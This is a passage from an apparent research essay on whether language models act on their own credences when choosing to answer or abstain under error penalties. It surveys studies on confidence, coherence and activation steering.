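| The credence plays no part in the decision | Flat, or set by the wording | No better than question difficulty allows | The probability has little effect |
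| The model has no stable credence | Irregular, with reversals on single questions | Poor, and changes with the wording | Decisions follow the rule |
| The model does not compare its credence with t | Flat | About as good as the score's | Decisions follow the probability but not t |
| The model weighs errors or refusals by costs of its own | Falls, with the cutoff in the wrong place | About as good as the score's | The cutoff is off by a similar amount |
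| The score is not the credence | Falls, but decisions do not match the score | Better or worse than the score's | Decisions follow the rule |
| The filter has better information | Falls | As good if the filter only has labels, worse if it also has a second look | Decisions follow the rule |

Several explanations can hold at once, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, a model with extreme credences would also produce flat coverage, because no tested threshold would change its decisions. Measuring all three things still rules out many of the explanations in the table, whereas a gap at a single threshold is compatible with all of them.

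### Unstable credences and unused thresholds

Some of Moon's models declined questions at a low threshold but answered them at a higher one, which no single credence can explain. One possible cause is that stating a threshold changes a model's credence, just as Ramsey noted that offering a bet may change the opinion it is meant to measure.

Stated probabilities can also contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looks for sets of bets that would make a sure profit from a model's forecasts, which is possible only if the forecasts are incoherent. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 questions about a stock's future for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The profit averaged about 0.2% of the amount staked and reached 1% in 6 of the 100 cases. Rounding could not have produced contradictions of this size, but they are still small. They could change decisions close to a threshold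 but could hardly explain why a model answers almost everything at a penalty of 100.

It is also unclear whether incoherence is a failing in a language model, as it is in a person. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024) ask in *Are Language Models Rational?* whether norms of coherence apply to these models at all. The inference from a gap requires only that the credence be stable enough to predict decisions, which is a weaker standard than coherence.

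Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this directly in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They asked models for 16 judgements and decisions on each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher result. Some prompts asked for a probability. Others asked for a decision and stated a probability threshold, the penalties for the two kinds of error, or the odds of a bet. Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all of a model's responses to a case with one number, its inferred degree of belief.

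For the most capable models, a belief inferred from some responses explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the others. It also explained about 60% to 80% of the variation in kinds of decision that the researchers had not used to fit their statistical model. Weaker models were much noisier. Their decisions sometimes reflected a shared belief, but on a scale that did not match the instructions.

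Capable models can therefore have usable degrees of belief and relate them to a stated threshold, at least in some tasks. This makes a general inability to do both a less likely explanation for the flat abstention rates that Wang and colleagues found. But the tasks differ in two ways that may matter. Smolin and Wilder's models judged events in the world rather than the correctness of their own answers, and they were not choosing whether to refuse to answer. A model might handle thresholds well and still tend strongly to answer whatever a user asks.

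The small models Moon tested fit the third row of the table better. OLMo 3, for instance, followed a supplied probability closely but hardly responded to the threshold.

### A score that is not the model's credence

Wang and colleagues treat a model's stated confidence as its belief, but acknowledge that its true internal probability may fit its decisions better. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction formally. It defines a model's confidence function as its credence in each possible answer, and a confidence estimator as a number that researchers calculate to approximate this credence.

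The caveat is reasonable, but if it holds, the models were extremely overconfident. At a penalty of 100 the threshold for answering is 0.99, and the models still answered nearly every question on Humanity's Last Exam. If they were acting on an internal probability, it must have been above 0.99 for nearly every question, yet at high penalties every model answered more than half of the questions wrong. The gap would then show that the models' stated confidence was a better guide than the credences they acted on, not that they failed to act on their credences.

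Moon also measured how closely decisions follow stated confidence. Under the original wording, the small models answered questions only 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below (95% interval 3 to 10 points). Ten of the twelve versions had enough questions on both sides of the threshold to be included. Either these models hardly use their credences or their stated confidence is a poor measure of them, and we can't tell which from this comparison.

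Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, developed a test that can help here. They ask for a model's probability in one conversation and its decision in another, then check that decisions shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. They also check that the decision adds no information about the truth once the stated probability is known.

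Suppose that a model states a confidence of 0.7 for each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. It releases 60, of which 48 (80%) are right, and withholds 40, of which 22 (55%) are right. Its decisions partly separate the right answers from the wrong ones, even though all 100 have the same stated confidence. The decisions must therefore draw on information that the stated confidence doesn't reflect, so the stated confidence can't fully represent the belief behind them.

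Yamin and colleagues ran the test on medical diagnosis tasks in four settings. Decisions contained extra information about the diagnosis, but only a little in the strongest models. The test requires no assumption about how the model values the outcomes. However, passing the second condition is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that states random probabilities and makes random decisions would also pass.

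Stated confidence may also measure something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that it predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. Confidence from token probabilities showed no such difference overall. This finding could also arise if stated confidence were a noisy estimate of correctness and the model applied a cutoff to it, so Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence shared with the token probabilities. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer but hardly predicted correctness, which suggests that stated confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit.

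A filter based on token probabilities could outscore a model whose decisions follow its stated confidence, because the two signals carry different information. The filter may also score higher because it had labelled examples. If the gap disappears when the model receives the same examples, that would support this second explanation.

### Separating beliefs from values

Choices depend on both beliefs and values, so different combinations of the two can lead to the same choice. If the penalty is 3 and a model gives an answer that has a 60% chance of being right, it may believe the chance is 90%. It may instead believe the chance is 60% but treat errors as less serious than the prompt says, or treat refusing to answer as a loss in itself.

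Suppose three models answer at a penalty of 3 whenever their real chance of being right is above 0.5, instead of the correct 0.75. The first overestimates its odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) threefold. The second has accurate credences but counts each penalty at a third of its stated size. The third also has accurate credences but treats every refusal as a loss of 1 point. The table shows the chance of being right above which each model answers.

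| Penalty | Correct threshold | Odds overestimated threefold | Penalty counted at a third | Refusal costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Varying the penalty distinguishes the third model from the other two. With a penalty of 1, the third model answers every question, while the others decline those they have less than a 0.25 chance of getting right. Varying the penalty also identifies a model that ignores it, since that model's cutoff stays the same.

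Changing the penalty cannot distinguish an overconfident model that triples its odds of being right from a model that discounts errors by treating the penalty as a third of its stated size. A model with accurate credences answers when its odds of being right exceed the penalty λ, and tripling the odds has the same effect on this comparison as dividing the penalty by three. An experimenter therefore needs evidence beyond these choices, such as how each model responds when it is told the probability that its answer is right. If that probability is 60% and the penalty is 3, the overconfident model should now abstain, provided it accepts the figure, while the model that discounts errors should still answer.

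Smolin and Wilder face the same ambiguity. Their statistical model includes a constant that can shift the cutoff by a fixed factor in the odds, which could represent either an inflated belief or a discounted error. They resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the probabilities a language model states are centred on its belief. This assumption is reasonable, but if the stated probabilities are systematically too high, the method will attribute part of the language model's overconfidence to its values.

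Yamin and colleagues reach a similar limit by a different argument. They assume that a model's values depend only on its action and the true outcome, not on the details of the case. Without this assumption, any behaviour would count as rational, because one could always suppose the model preferred whatever it did in each case.

Ramsey tried to get around the problem by starting with propositions whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Choices between bets on these propositions reveal how much the person values other things, and once those values are known, further choices reveal the person's other beliefs. A model's own correctness is probably not neutral in this way, since training often rewards right answers. Elliott's later theorem, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, does not need such propositions.

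How a model itself weighs errors and refusals could explain even the most extreme results. For example, with a credence of 0.9 and a penalty of 100, answering has an expected score of −9.1, but a model that treated each refusal as a loss of 10 points would still answer. However, adding the "I abstain" line to Moon's prompt sharply raised abstention at an unchanged threshold. The model's values could explain this only if the line greatly changed how it weighs errors or refusals, and values that depend so much on wording could not be used to predict what the model will do next.

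### Why equal scores do not prove that credences are used

The two methods can score the same even if the model is not acting on its credences. Scores also converge when the questions are very easy or the threshold is very high, and differences in coverage, selection and answer quality may cancel out.

A model can match the filter by becoming cautious when prompted. With the "I abstain" line, Moon's prompted models matched the filter at a threshold of 0.75, but only because their nearly constant caution happened to suit that penalty.

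There may be no gap even if a model decides whether to answer using only the general difficulty of the question. Suppose that 50 of 100 questions concern famous people and 50 concern obscure ones, and that a model gets 90% of the first group right and 20% of the second. If it considers only the person's fame, and answers only the questions about famous people, it gets 45 right and 5 wrong. At a penalty of 3 this earns 30 points, exactly what a filter would earn if its score reflected only the type of question.

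One could still call this a credence. Someone who thinks "I usually get this kind of question right" has a reason to be confident, and on Ramsey's account acting on that thought is enough. But it is not a judgement about the particular answer. If the model also judged particular answers and used those judgements, it would tend to withhold the 5 wrong answers in the easy group. It should also tend to withhold answers where it lacks knowledge but other models do well. Moon's control with another model's labels found no sign of this in OLMo 3.

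Altering a model's internal state, as Herrmann and Levinstein propose, gives more direct evidence of whether the model uses that state. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma 3 27B abstain less by pushing its activations in a high-confidence direction, and more by pushing them the opposite way. They had derived this direction from trials in which the model could already abstain, so it may partly encode the inclination to abstain. Kumaran's later study avoids this problem by using the model's state before any mention of abstention. Adding the resulting direction in Gemma 4 also changed how often the model abstained. But this direction was for stated confidence, which in the same study tracked commitment more closely than correctness. It may therefore influence the decision to abstain without being a credence that the answer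 is right.
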